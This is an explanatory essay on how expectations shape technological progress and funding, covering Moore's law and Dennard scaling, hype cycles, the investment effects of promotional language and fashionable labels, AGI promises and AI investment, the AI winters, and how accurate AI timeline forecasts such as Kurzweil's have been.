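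The real gain was probably smaller. Figures that Intel published in 2015 imply that the average area per transistor shrank by only 38% per generation between the 130- and 22-nanometre generations, whereas the standard description of Moore's law implies that it halves each time. The shortfall arose mainly because the increasingly complex wiring in Intel's processors took up space. Intel kept to its two-year schedule, but at 38% per generation, density doubles only every 2.9 years, hardly faster than if the area had halved every three years.

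### Management tool, prophecy or physics

Lécuyer (2020) argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore designed the law as a tool and used it to push his own engineers, sell chips and outcompete other companies. In Lécuyer's account, Intel could not keep to the law unless other companies developed the materials and equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted it throughout the industry and set up the roadmaps.

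The origin of the 1965 article supports part of this. According to the Computer History Museum, Moore first wrote it as an internal document to encourage Fairchild's customers to use the most advanced chips in their new computers. But a sales argument can also be an honest forecast, and Moore wasn't the only person making one. In *Moore's Law at Forty*, Moore (2006) recalls a 1964 conference panel with executives from several leading chip companies. His remark that nobody planned around the law in 1975 suggests that the industry began doing so only later, although he was looking back after thirty years and may have played down his own intentions.

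Mead put more weight on belief. In 1992 he said Moore's observation "gave us permission to believe" that the trend would continue. Mead and others then did calculations that showed transistors could become much smaller, and the results persuaded more people to work on shrinking them. He added that people who had seen the law hold for two or three generations could believe in a couple more, even when they couldn't see how to get there. His account also depends on physics, since the calculations could have shown that transistors couldn't become much smaller.

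Other writers attribute Moore's law mainly to physics. As Mody reports, Kevin Kelly argues that the law is inherent in the materials, so people could do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. The historian David Brock instead compares it to a law passed by Congress, and says the leading companies agreed to maintain Moore's law because it helped them coordinate.

The physical argument rests largely on a scaling rule that takes its name from the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

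*P* = *CV*²*f*

where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is how often it switches each second. Suppose engineers reduce all its dimensions and the voltage to 0.7 of their old values. Capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the transistor can switch 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast. Its power use becomes 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, which is 0.49 of the old value. Its area is also 0.49 of the old value, so a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, runs 43% faster and gives off no more heat.

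Making transistors smaller had few drawbacks, which is rare for an engineering improvement. Each generation of chips was both better and cheaper, so customers had good reason to buy it even if they had never heard of Moore's law. Physics can explain why shrinking transistors was so beneficial for so long, but it doesn't explain the timing. The interval between generations shortened from three years to two in the 1990s, which counts against the strong view that people could do little to alter the pace.

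### Kurzweil's reply to the expectations view

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who described Moore's law as "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil replied that Moore's law was one example of a more general trend, and that computing had been improving exponentially since the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, long before Moore's law was stated.

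Nordhaus's data support this reply, at least from the Second World War on. In his figures, computing power per dollar grew faster in the two decades before Moore's article than in the two decades after it, so computing could evidently improve exponentially without a published target.

Isaac could accept all this, because his remark was about chips. Vacuum tubes and single transistors may have improved without a shared timetable because fewer companies had to coordinate. By the 1990s chip making involved many specialised suppliers, and the trend may have come to depend on a shared target even though it began without one. Kurzweil's argument refutes the claim that expectations drove progress throughout the history of computing, but it leaves open whether they sped up one part of it.

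### When the target was no longer enough

If belief alone could sustain the trend, chips should have kept improving for as long as the industry stayed committed. That commitment was strong in 2002. In a quotation published by the Computer History Museum, Craig Barrett, then Intel's chief executive, called Moore's law an expectation that everybody at the company accepted, and he refused to treat growing complexity as an excuse.

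At about the same time, Dennard's rule stopped working. Once transistors were smaller than about 100 nanometres, electrons could leak through them even when they were switched off. To limit the leakage, engineers had to reduce the voltage by less. If the voltage stays the same in the example above, power use per transistor becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, or about 1. A chip with twice as many transistors then gives off twice as much heat. Because of this heat, clock speeds stalled and manufacturers turned to chips with several processors. Flamm found that processor performance improved far more slowly after 2000 than in the late 1990s, even though new generations still arrived every two years.

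Rising costs were the next problem. For decades the price of processing a square centimetre of silicon had hardly changed, according to Mack in IEEE Spectrum. Lithography machines became 100 times as expensive over 35 years, but they also worked 100 times as fast. The share of working chips rose from about 20% in the 1970s to between 80% and 90%. In the decade before 2015, however, the cost per square centimetre rose by about 10% a year. The area per transistor shrank by about 25% a year, so transistors still got about 17% cheaper annually, compared with 25% if the cost of silicon had stayed flat.

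The industry's 1992 roadmap was too optimistic. It projected that processing costs would fall from $4.00 per square centimetre to $3.50 by 2007. It also allowed for 400-millimetre wafers from 1998, because larger wafers spread the cost of each step over more chips, but manufacturers moved to 300 millimetres only around 2002. They expected 450-millimetre wafers with the 22-nanometre generation, which Intel introduced in 2012 without them. Extreme ultraviolet lithography was due as early as 2004, and chip makers were still waiting for it in 2015. Suppliers could use the roadmap to see when the industry wanted a machine, but setting a date did not guarantee that the machine would work or be profitable.

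The two-year cycle ended in 2014 with Intel's 14-nanometre generation. Intel did not expect to sell processors from the next generation until late 2019. It had marketed the cycle as "tick-tock", and acknowledged in its 2016 annual report that the cycle was over. Some of the delay may have been Intel's own fault. But Flamm also found that prices were falling more slowly for memory chips and for chips that contract manufacturers made for other companies, so the slowdown was not limited to Intel.

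The chip industry probably lost faith in Moore's law because chips had become harder to improve, though someone who thinks belief drives progress could argue that the loss of faith caused the slowdown. Intel and others reportedly left the international roadmap around 2012, and a survey from about 2015 found that only a quarter of semiconductor business leaders expected Moore's law to continue for the foreseeable future. But leakage and heat had become serious problems about ten years earlier, while Intel's leaders were still fully committed. The loss of faith may then have made things worse, since a supplier that doubts the schedule has less reason to invest in meeting it.

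Predictions of the law's end had also been wrong many times. In 1982 the historians Ernest Braun and Stuart Macdonald wrote that nobody expected the law to last much longer. In 1996 one industry expert gave conventional lithography three to five more years at most. If chip makers had believed such warnings and cut their investment, the warnings might have come true. Their confidence probably helped them get past obstacles they had the means to overcome, but it could not restore the scaling rule once voltages stopped falling.

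Computing power per dollar has kept growing since the two-year cycle ended, and for AI chips the growth rate has stayed close to its long-run average. But spending on those chips has risen far faster than the chip industry's sales did in the 1990s, and much of that money comes from investors who expect AI to become far more profitable than it is today.

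## How promises attract and lose money and attention

Chip makers could agree on a target because they had decades of past results to extrapolate from. Backers of a newer technology have fewer results to show, so they have to raise money on what it might do later. Sociologists have described how such promises win and lose support, and economists have measured parts of this process.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

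*Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) argued that people turn promises into requirements. Suppose a group of researchers says that a new battery could double the range of electric cars. If funders believe them, the group gets money and a few years in which nobody expects a profit. The funders set a target in return, perhaps a working battery within three years at a certain price. The researchers must now deliver what they had offered as a possibility. After three years the funders compare the battery with the target, and then extend the funding, accept a revised promise or withdraw.

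Rivals join in because they fear being left behind. Van Lente's example is the race for high-definition television. In 1986 Japan proposed its own system as the world standard. European governments and electronics companies started a competing project, partly to protect their television industry, and the United States soon began work on a standard too. In 1990 an American company announced a fully digital system, which made the Japanese and European designs outdated, and Europe abandoned its system in 1993. High-definition television eventually arrived, so the promise was sound, but much of the early money went into systems that few people watched.

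*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) defines technological expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". People use these expectations in the present, whether or not they come true. According to *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003), they matter most before a technology has shown its practical value, when its backers still have to keep attracting investment.

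Joly says in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* that a promise needs an urgent problem and a credible source. Promoters often create the urgency by pointing to foreign competitors. They can gain credibility by presenting progress as a law, such as Moore's law, which suggests that the predicted progress will happen whatever anyone does. Joly points out that such laws hold only if people keep supplying the money and effort. A chart of steady exponential progress can therefore work as a promise even if its data are accurate.

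Early support can also make a technology better than its alternatives, so its later success doesn't prove that it was the best choice at the start. Users find faults, suppliers develop parts and larger factories lower the cost, while a neglected rival gets none of this help. Joly thinks, for example, that investment in genetically modified crops shut out ecological farming methods that might have worked well.

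Promises can also delay investment. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* describes how open-ended promises about nanotechnology were effective in policy debates but made companies reluctant to develop products. Nobody had said what customers would want, so each company waited for others to find out.

### The hype cycle and its missing technologies

The best-known model of how expectations rise and fall is the hype cycle, introduced in 1995 by Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research and advisory company Gartner. A new technology attracts notice, climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", then falls into a "trough of disillusionment". It recovers gradually as people learn what it is good for, and reaches a plateau of routine use.

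*Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* reports Fenn's own account that the chart began as a warning to buyers. Later, companies used it to time their purchases, and some bought during the trough to get ahead of competitors. If enough buyers do this, they help bring about the recovery the chart predicts.

But most technologies don't follow the curve. In 2024, The Economist traced technologies through decades of Gartner's charts and estimated that perhaps a fifth went from excitement through disappointment to wide use. Many others spread without those swings. Of those that fell into the trough, six in ten never came out. Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* acknowledges that some technologies never recover.

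The investor Michael Mullany had reached a similar conclusion from the charts for 2000 to 2016. *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes his explanation for the curve's appeal, which is that people remember the technologies that came back, such as online shopping, and forget the ones that disappeared. Gartner makes forgetting easier by dropping some technologies from the charts without explanation. The writer David Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared on the charts in 2006, already rising from a trough, without ever having been shown at a peak.

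*Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) found different patterns of excitement and disappointment in internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. A technology with many possible uses can survive a failure more easily because its supporters can turn to another use.

Another weakness of the hype cycle is that one curve cannot represent everyone's expectations. Business customers can be disappointed while investors and developers increase their spending. Gartner put generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, in the trough in 2025, according to SpotlightAR's *Key findings from the Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025). Yet spending on AI chips was rising steeply, and Gartner (2026) still described AI investment as strong, although companies got uneven value from it.

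### How much money enthusiasm moves

Funders keep the grant applications they reject, so researchers can measure the effect of enthusiastic language on funding. In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (2024), Peng, Qiu and colleagues analysed tens of thousands of successful and unsuccessful applications to the US National Institutes of Health, the US National Science Foundation and Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, counting words such as "groundbreaking" and "unprecedented". Applications with the largest share of promotional words were up to twice as likely to be funded as those with the smallest.

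Reviewers may have rewarded the ideas in the successful applications rather than the promotional words. Peng and colleagues found that applications with more promotional language also proposed more innovative work, and that the resulting papers attracted more citations. They also altered the promotional words by computer and found signs that these words help to convey an idea, but no real review panel judged the altered applications.

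Researchers do exaggerate on purpose, however. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly before the present boom. Many admitted that they often had to make slightly exaggerated promises to win funds, but also worried that hype would lead people to expect more than they could deliver. If a funder's budget is fixed, such exaggeration moves money between laboratories. It speeds up progress only if it enlarges the budget or directs the money to better work.

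Company names provide a cleaner test because a company can change its name without changing its business. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied 95 companies that took internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares rose about 74% more than expected given the market's movement. The gain was similar whether or not a company did much business on the internet. A follow-up study by Cooper, Rau and others found that, after the crash, companies that dropped their internet names gained about 64% over 60 days.

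The same thing happened with blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind Bitcoin. In December 2017 the drinks maker Long Island Iced Tea renamed itself Long Blockchain, and its share price nearly tripled in a day. In *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (2019), Cheng, De Franco and colleagues examined the first blockchain announcements that American companies filed with the financial regulator. When a company had only vague plans, its share price jumped and then lost most of the gain within about a month.

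These studies show that a fashionable label can raise a share price by itself. But when one investor buys shares from another, the company receives none of the money. The higher price helps fund research only if the company sells new shares, borrows against its shares or uses them to hire staff.

In *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (2013), Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf followed American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004. Those first funded in a boom were more likely to go bankrupt. But those that went public were worth more on their first day of trading than similar companies first funded in quieter years, and they had more patents, which other inventors cited more often.

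Booms may simply occur when there are more good ideas to fund. To separate the effect of plentiful money from that of better ideas, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much money had recently gone into buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and other large investors often decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, so money for buyouts and start-ups tends to rise together, even when start-ups' ideas are no better than before. The pattern held when they used only the variation in start-up funding linked to buyout fundraising. Plentiful money apparently led investors to try riskier and more original ideas.

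A boom can produce more failures and still create more total value, as an invented example shows. In a quiet year, an investor backs ten start-ups. Five fail, and the other five end up worth $20 million each, or $100 million in total. In a boom, eight of ten fail, but the remaining two end up worth $60 million each, or $120 million in total. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf showed that booms produce both more failures and more valuable successes, but not that booms raise the total.

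### Present AI investment and the promise of AGI

AI now attracts far more money. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January 2023 was the industry's largest partnership until then, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, and in February 2026 it announced another $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. The largest technology companies spend even more. Early in 2026, Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion, mostly for data centres and their equipment.

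Companies were using the AI label to raise money before ChatGPT. In *The State of AI 2019*, the London investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies. In about 40% of them, it found no evidence that AI mattered to the product. Yet start-ups with an AI label raised 15% to 50% more in a funding round than other software companies. Outside databases had often applied the label, so the start-ups hadn't necessarily misled anyone.

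Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises of AGI outlast ordinary hype because nobody can disprove them. A company that promises a better phone next year has to deliver one, but a company that promises AGI can change what the term means, what the system will do, when it will come and how it will make money.

The argument fits the most general promises, such as abundance for everyone, better than specific ones. He himself reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profits, which accountants could check. Investors also see smaller promises tested every few months, when a new model comes out. Joly observes that people rarely test a general promise directly but may lose faith in it when specific ones fail. The failure of early gene therapy, for example, led public authorities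 to question the promise of biotechnology as a whole.

Newspapers help spread the promises. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) examined chatbot companies' websites, statements by prominent technology figures and 86 *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He found that companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge despite their errors. The newspaper's coverage focused on chatbots' uncanny behaviour, a battle between technology giants, and visions of salvation or catastrophe. It described the competition as a battle more often than the companies' leaders did. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper that talk of a race sometimes worried him.

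Bareis selected the articles for their focus on chatbots' abilities and interpreted them himself. He didn't compare the coverage with investment, so his study can't show how much money the coverage attracted. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months, which would have interested journalists and investors even without dramatic headlines. Bareis also defines hype from the outset as exaggerated and implausible, so his method can't identify which promises were reasonable. Some look more reasonable now that models can finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

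Warnings about AI attract attention much as promises do. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on the risk that AI could cause human extinction and found many bold claims with little support. They describe how such warnings reached the European Commission and a Californian bill on AI safety. But attention does not always lead to action. California's governor vetoed the bill, and Bareis notes that no company complied when an open letter in 2023 asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months.

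### A forecast that told investors to trust the trend

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the most influential cases for extending AI trends in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought it strikingly plausible that AGI would arrive by 2027, and wrote that this forecast required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". Computing power for training was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were having about the same effect. Together they increased what he called effective computing power about tenfold a year, and would increase it about 100,000-fold between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. He expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents that could use a computer.

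Unlike the promises that Belsunces Gonçalves describes, this forecast had a date and intermediate figures that readers could check. It also depended on spending, because chips get only about 1.5 times cheaper each year, so computing power can triple annually only if the budget doubles. Aschenbrenner expected total AI investment to reach about $1 trillion a year by 2027. Readers who believed the forecast had a reason to invest, which would help it come true.

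Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund named after the essay, and the founders of the payments company Stripe and other technology investors backed it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that by mid-2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% in the first half of that year. The gain probably attracted more money than the essay alone could have. The fund mostly traded shares, including shares in chip and electricity companies, so its effect on AI research was indirect.

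People in politics also read the essay. Ivanka Trump publicly recommended it, and its argument that the United States had to reach AGI before China fit the existing mood in Washington. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted such a government project, but the commission could have reached the idea without him.

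### Whether investors are responding to promises or results

Investors can reply that they are paying for results. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had risen from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Its computing capacity had grown at almost the same rate over those years, from 0.2 to 0.6 and then about 1.9 gigawatts. Customers are paying these sums for products they can use now. The largest technology companies also fund most of their data centres from profits on advertising, online shopping and cloud computing, although several have begun to borrow heavily.

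But results alone do not explain the amounts invested. OpenAI's $110 billion round was more than five times its annualised revenue at the end of 2025. Investors who value a company at many times its revenue must expect much larger revenue later. That expectation may be sound, since revenue was tripling every year. A full explanation would have to show whether investors are relying on such evidence or on enthusiasm they would have without it.

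Revenue is harder to interpret when investors are also suppliers. Amazon sells computing power and Nvidia sells chips, and OpenAI can buy both with the money these companies invest in it. Many start-ups that buy access to AI models also pay with venture capital. If confidence in AI collapsed, part of the revenue that seems to justify the investment would disappear. Sales to hospitals, law firms and manufacturers that pay out of their ordinary earnings are better evidence that the investment is justified, especially if these customers renew at prices that cover the supplier's costs.

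The timing of investment could also help show whether investors respond to results. If they do, investment should change after unexpectedly good or bad tests of a model, but not after speeches that contain no new information. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it had apparently trained cheaply, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Investors were clearly reacting to a technical result. But within months the shares had more than recovered and the big companies had raised their spending plans, so the same result could support opposite expectations.

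A more systematic study would compare companies with similar products, growth and revenue, and check whether those that make bolder promises raise more money. It would also look for companies that gain from an AI label alone, as the drinks maker did from blockchain. A long period in which the models stopped improving would be the most informative case. If investment continued while executives still promised AGI, the promises would be the more likely cause. If investment fell quickly, investors had probably been watching the results.

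### The AI winters

Machine translation was an early case of AI losing its funders' confidence. In 1954, researchers at Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. They suggested that machine translation might be largely solved within three to five years. In 1966, a committee advising the US government found that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the American funding ended.

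In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. One reason was that methods that worked on toy problems failed on larger ones. If a program has 30 options at each step, looking ten steps ahead means considering about 590 trillion sequences. The government then withdrew support for AI research at all but a few universities.

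In these two cases, critics judged the field against the promises it had broken. The American military cuts of the 1970s had other causes too. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct military purpose, which affected open-ended work in many sciences. DARPA, the department's research agency, which had been AI's main supporter, began to demand practical results.

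Researchers could keep their promises and still lose funding. In 1971 DARPA started a five-year programme to build a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and less than 10% error. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met the target in 1976, with 1,011 words and about 5% error, but DARPA did not fund the planned next stage. Harpy understood only sentences that followed a narrow grammar, so it met the written requirement but was not what the military wanted.

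The AI boom of the 1980s began with expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. One helped Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' computers and saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. In 1982 Japan launched its Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason and converse. Britain, the European Community and the United States responded with their own programmes, much as they did in high-definition television. DARPA planned to spend about $1 billion over ten years, with goals that included a self-driving military vehicle and a computerised assistant for fighter pilots.

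At a 1984 meeting of AI researchers, Drew McDermott of Yale warned that disappointed expectations could lead to an "AI winter", in which companies and government would abandon the field. Three years later Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office and cut AI budgets sharply, because he thought expert systems had little room left to improve. The Japanese project ended in 1992 without producing computers that could converse. By one count, more than 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been bought by the end of 1993.

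Broken promises explain only part of this collapse as well. Expert systems were expensive to maintain because specialists had to keep revising thousands of rules. Many AI companies also sold specialised computers for the programming language Lisp. That business failed because ordinary computers were improving so fast that around 1987 workstations could do the same work for much less money.

Galanos doubts that "winter" is the right word for these periods. AI is a collection of methods, and many of them continued to develop under other names while funders avoided the label "AI". The word "winter" also implies that funding falls and recovers like the seasons, but Galanos finds specific causes each time, including academic rivalry, politics and international competition. Funders often wanted industrial or military tools, while researchers had promised machines that could think. Some of the tools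 worked, and according to DARPA, one planning program that the US military used in the 1991 Gulf War saved enough to repay all of the agency's earlier spending on AI.

The winters also help test whether progress slows when expectations collapse. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues gathered figures on the computing power that developers used to train notable AI systems. Until about 2010, this computing power doubled roughly every 20 months. Computing became cheaper at almost exactly the same rate, which suggests that typical training budgets hardly grew for decades, through booms and winters alike. After that, the computing power used doubled about every six months. This is fourfold growth a year, and cheaper hardware explains only about 1.5-fold.

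The early data are too sparse to rule out a dip of several years, but they suggest that the winters did not stop the growth in computing, which had many customers outside AI. AI researchers lost people, time and the additional growth that large budgets make possible. Neural networks, the basis of today's models, had little support for much of the 1970s and again from the late 1990s, and might have advanced sooner with more support. But money alone would not have been enough. If computing has become about 1.5 times cheaper every year, a dollar in 1990 bought less than a millionth of the computing power it buys today.

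### Whether bubbles are worth their cost

Some writers think societies need periods of excessive enthusiasm. The economist Carlota Perez, in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s, from mechanised factories to information technology. In each, investors became so excited that they paid for far more infrastructure than customers yet needed. After a crash, other companies used what was left to spread the technology through the economy. Perez thinks governments have to restrain finance and help create demand for this to happen.

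Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber make a bolder case in *Boom* (2024). They distinguish bubbles in which people bet that the future will be very different, as with the internet, from those in which people bet that an existing trend will continue, as with house prices before 2008. The first kind, they argue, can overcome excessive caution and get people to build, at the same time, things that depend on one another. The shared belief then works much like the chip industry's roadmap. However, they chose mostly successful examples, and it is a stretch to call some of them bubbles. Governments paid for the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, and nobody could resell either at a profit.

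Britain's railway boom of the 1840s was both useful and wasteful. In 1846 Parliament approved about 9,500 miles of new line. Companies never built about a third of the railways it authorised during the boom, and share prices collapsed, but the lines they did build served the country for generations. The economic historian Mark Casson later designed an alternative network and estimated that about 13,000 miles of well-planned track could have provided the same service as the 20,000 miles Britain had by 1914. That would make about a third of the network unnecessary, though no planner in 1846 could have known where people and industry would be decades later.

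During the internet boom of the late 1990s, executives at the telecommunications company WorldCom said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and a US government report repeated the figure. At that rate, traffic would grow 2,000-fold in three years. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found that traffic had grown about that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but afterwards only doubled each year, an eightfold increase over three years. Companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and several went bankrupt. The unused fibre later made it cheaper to carry video and other data.

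The fibre counts as a benefit of the bubble only if it is worth more than what people would otherwise have done with the money. Nobody can observe that alternative, and the projects that survived are easier to see than those that never started. AI companies received about half of the world's venture capital in 2025, according to the data company Crunchbase. Other fields may not have lost money, because the total also grew, but they compete with AI companies for engineers, electricity and chips.

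Enthusiasm may also narrow AI research. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos found that the variety of topics in AI papers had stopped growing in the 2010s, and that companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities. A narrower field would have fewer alternatives ready if today's main approach reached its limits.

AI equipment also loses its value much faster than railways or fibre. If the performance that a dollar buys keeps growing by 49% a year, a five-year-old chip delivers only about a seventh as much per dollar of its original price as a new one. If the boom ended, investors could not leave the chips unused for a decade, as they did with fibre. Buildings and power connections would last longer, as would better algorithms and their developers' skills.

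## Whether enthusiasm makes predicted dates too early

AI chips lose value so quickly that investors have to be right about when advanced AI will arrive, not only whether it will. Critics say enthusiasm makes people expect it too soon.

### How enthusiasm could bias a date

Optimists about AI are more likely to enter AI research. Someone who expects human-level AI within 20 years has more reason to work on it than someone who expects it in 200, so experts may have been optimistic before they knew much about AI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* found that researchers working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. This bias would leave a lasting gap between the predictions of insiders and outsiders. But insiders' greater knowledge could also explain the gap, and AI Impacts could not rule that out.

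Early dates also get more publicity. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so anyone collecting predictions from the books will find only early ones. Such a bias would make public statements give earlier dates than surveys of similar people, and they do, by less than ten years on AI Impacts' rough estimate.

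Some forecasters gain from predicting short timelines. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the heads of AI companies want to promote their work and raise money, but also know the most about the next generation of models. If financial interest biases their forecasts, they should predict dates that are too early more often than people who have the same information but no financial stake.

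People may also give too much weight to vivid demonstrations. Someone who has just had a fluent conversation with a machine may forget how much it still can't do. If so, predicted dates should suddenly become earlier after an impressive release and gradually become later as the novelty fades, even if measured progress stays the same.

Other pressures make predicted dates too late. Professors have a reason to predict human-level AI in fifty years rather than five, because the shorter prediction could make them look like cranks and the longer one can't be checked until after they retire.

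### Scoring Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil is a good test case because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) divided the material on 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers was harsher, with 30% true and 57% false.

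The predictions for 2019 did worse. In 2020, 34 volunteers judged 105 statements and rated about 12% true and 52% false, with the rest in between. They were unanimous on only five statements, all about virtual reality and all judged false. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through lenses. The highest-rated statement, that the human underclass would still be an issue, required no new technology. But the second-highest, that databases would record nearly every move people make, was far from obvious in 1999.

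Kurzweil's own scores are much higher. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that early in 2010 he counted 108 predictions for 2009 and judged 102 of them either correct or "essentially correct", his term for predictions that would come true within a few years. Later that year, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 127 correct or essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong.

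Much of the difference comes from vague wording. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He counts this as correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore music players as pins. He also predicted displays that project images directly onto the eye, and counts that as correct because a few existed. He points out that he never said they would be common, but a volunteer who read the book as a description of everyday life would mark the prediction false.

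If a prediction is interpreted loosely, it can already be true when it is made. In 2005 Kurzweil told a TED audience that computers would disappear by 2010. John Rennie notes in his IEEE Spectrum article that if smartphones count as disappeared computers, much of the audience may already have had one.

The score also depends on how the judge divides a forecast into separate predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel in 2009, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions and gets six right. If a judge splits one of the wrong predictions into four statements that all depend on the same mistake, the score falls from 60% to 46%. If the judge instead splits one of the right predictions into four,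 the score rises to 69%.

The programmer Dan Luu used a stricter standard. One of Kurzweil's admirers had cited a Wikipedia list of his predictions as evidence of 86% accuracy, but *futurist predictions*, Luu's review, scored the same list at 7%. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, so Kurzweil's low score is not unusual among professional futurists.

| Judge | Year predicted | Number of statements | Correct or mostly correct |
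|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, late 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers in 2020 | 2019 | 105 | about 24% |

Even a score of 30% may be respectable for specific claims about a distant year, and nobody has measured how well an informed person without Kurzweil's theory would have done. But most of his false predictions were too early, describing technology that had not arrived or was still rare.

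Kurzweil's predictions may be about ten years early, or technology may take twice as long as he expects. In either case, a prediction he made in 1999 about 2009 would come true in 2019. His 1999 predictions about 2019 would come true in 2029 in the first case and in 2039 in the second, so scoring them a third time in 2029 could help show which explanation is right.

Kurzweil's forecast of longer lives is a clearer sign of enthusiasm. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would rise by more than a year annually within a decade. According to Luu, it was rising by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016, Kurzweil expected gains of more than a year annually to begin around 2029, 18 years later than his 2001 forecast implied.

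Kurzweil's forecasts for AI have held up better. He expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. In 2010, Rennie reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers thought Kurzweil's date of 2029 for an AI that could pass as human was highly unrealistic. Kurzweil has kept that date, and many other forecasters have since moved theirs closer to it.

### Sixty years of predictions about AI

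Judging whether a whole field is too optimistic takes more than one person's record. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed 257 predictions about AI dating back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. People with relevant expertise made 62 of the dated predictions, and journalists, writers and amateurs made the other 33. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

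The data partly support the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, because 34% of the experts and 39% of the non-experts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. A forecaster who picks a date that far off can claim to be working on something important, but will probably have left the job by the time the prediction fails. The predicted dates were also often fifty years apart, and Armstrong and Sotala saw no difference between experts and non-experts.

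They had expected experts to do badly. People learn to predict well by facing similar problems repeatedly and soon finding out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. People who predict when human-level AI will arrive don't get that feedback until it does.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, with a similar number of years between when each prediction was made and the date it gave. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because by 2012 only predictions with early dates could have failed. If one researcher in 1970 expected AI by 1990 and another expected it by 2040, only the first prediction could be in the failed group.

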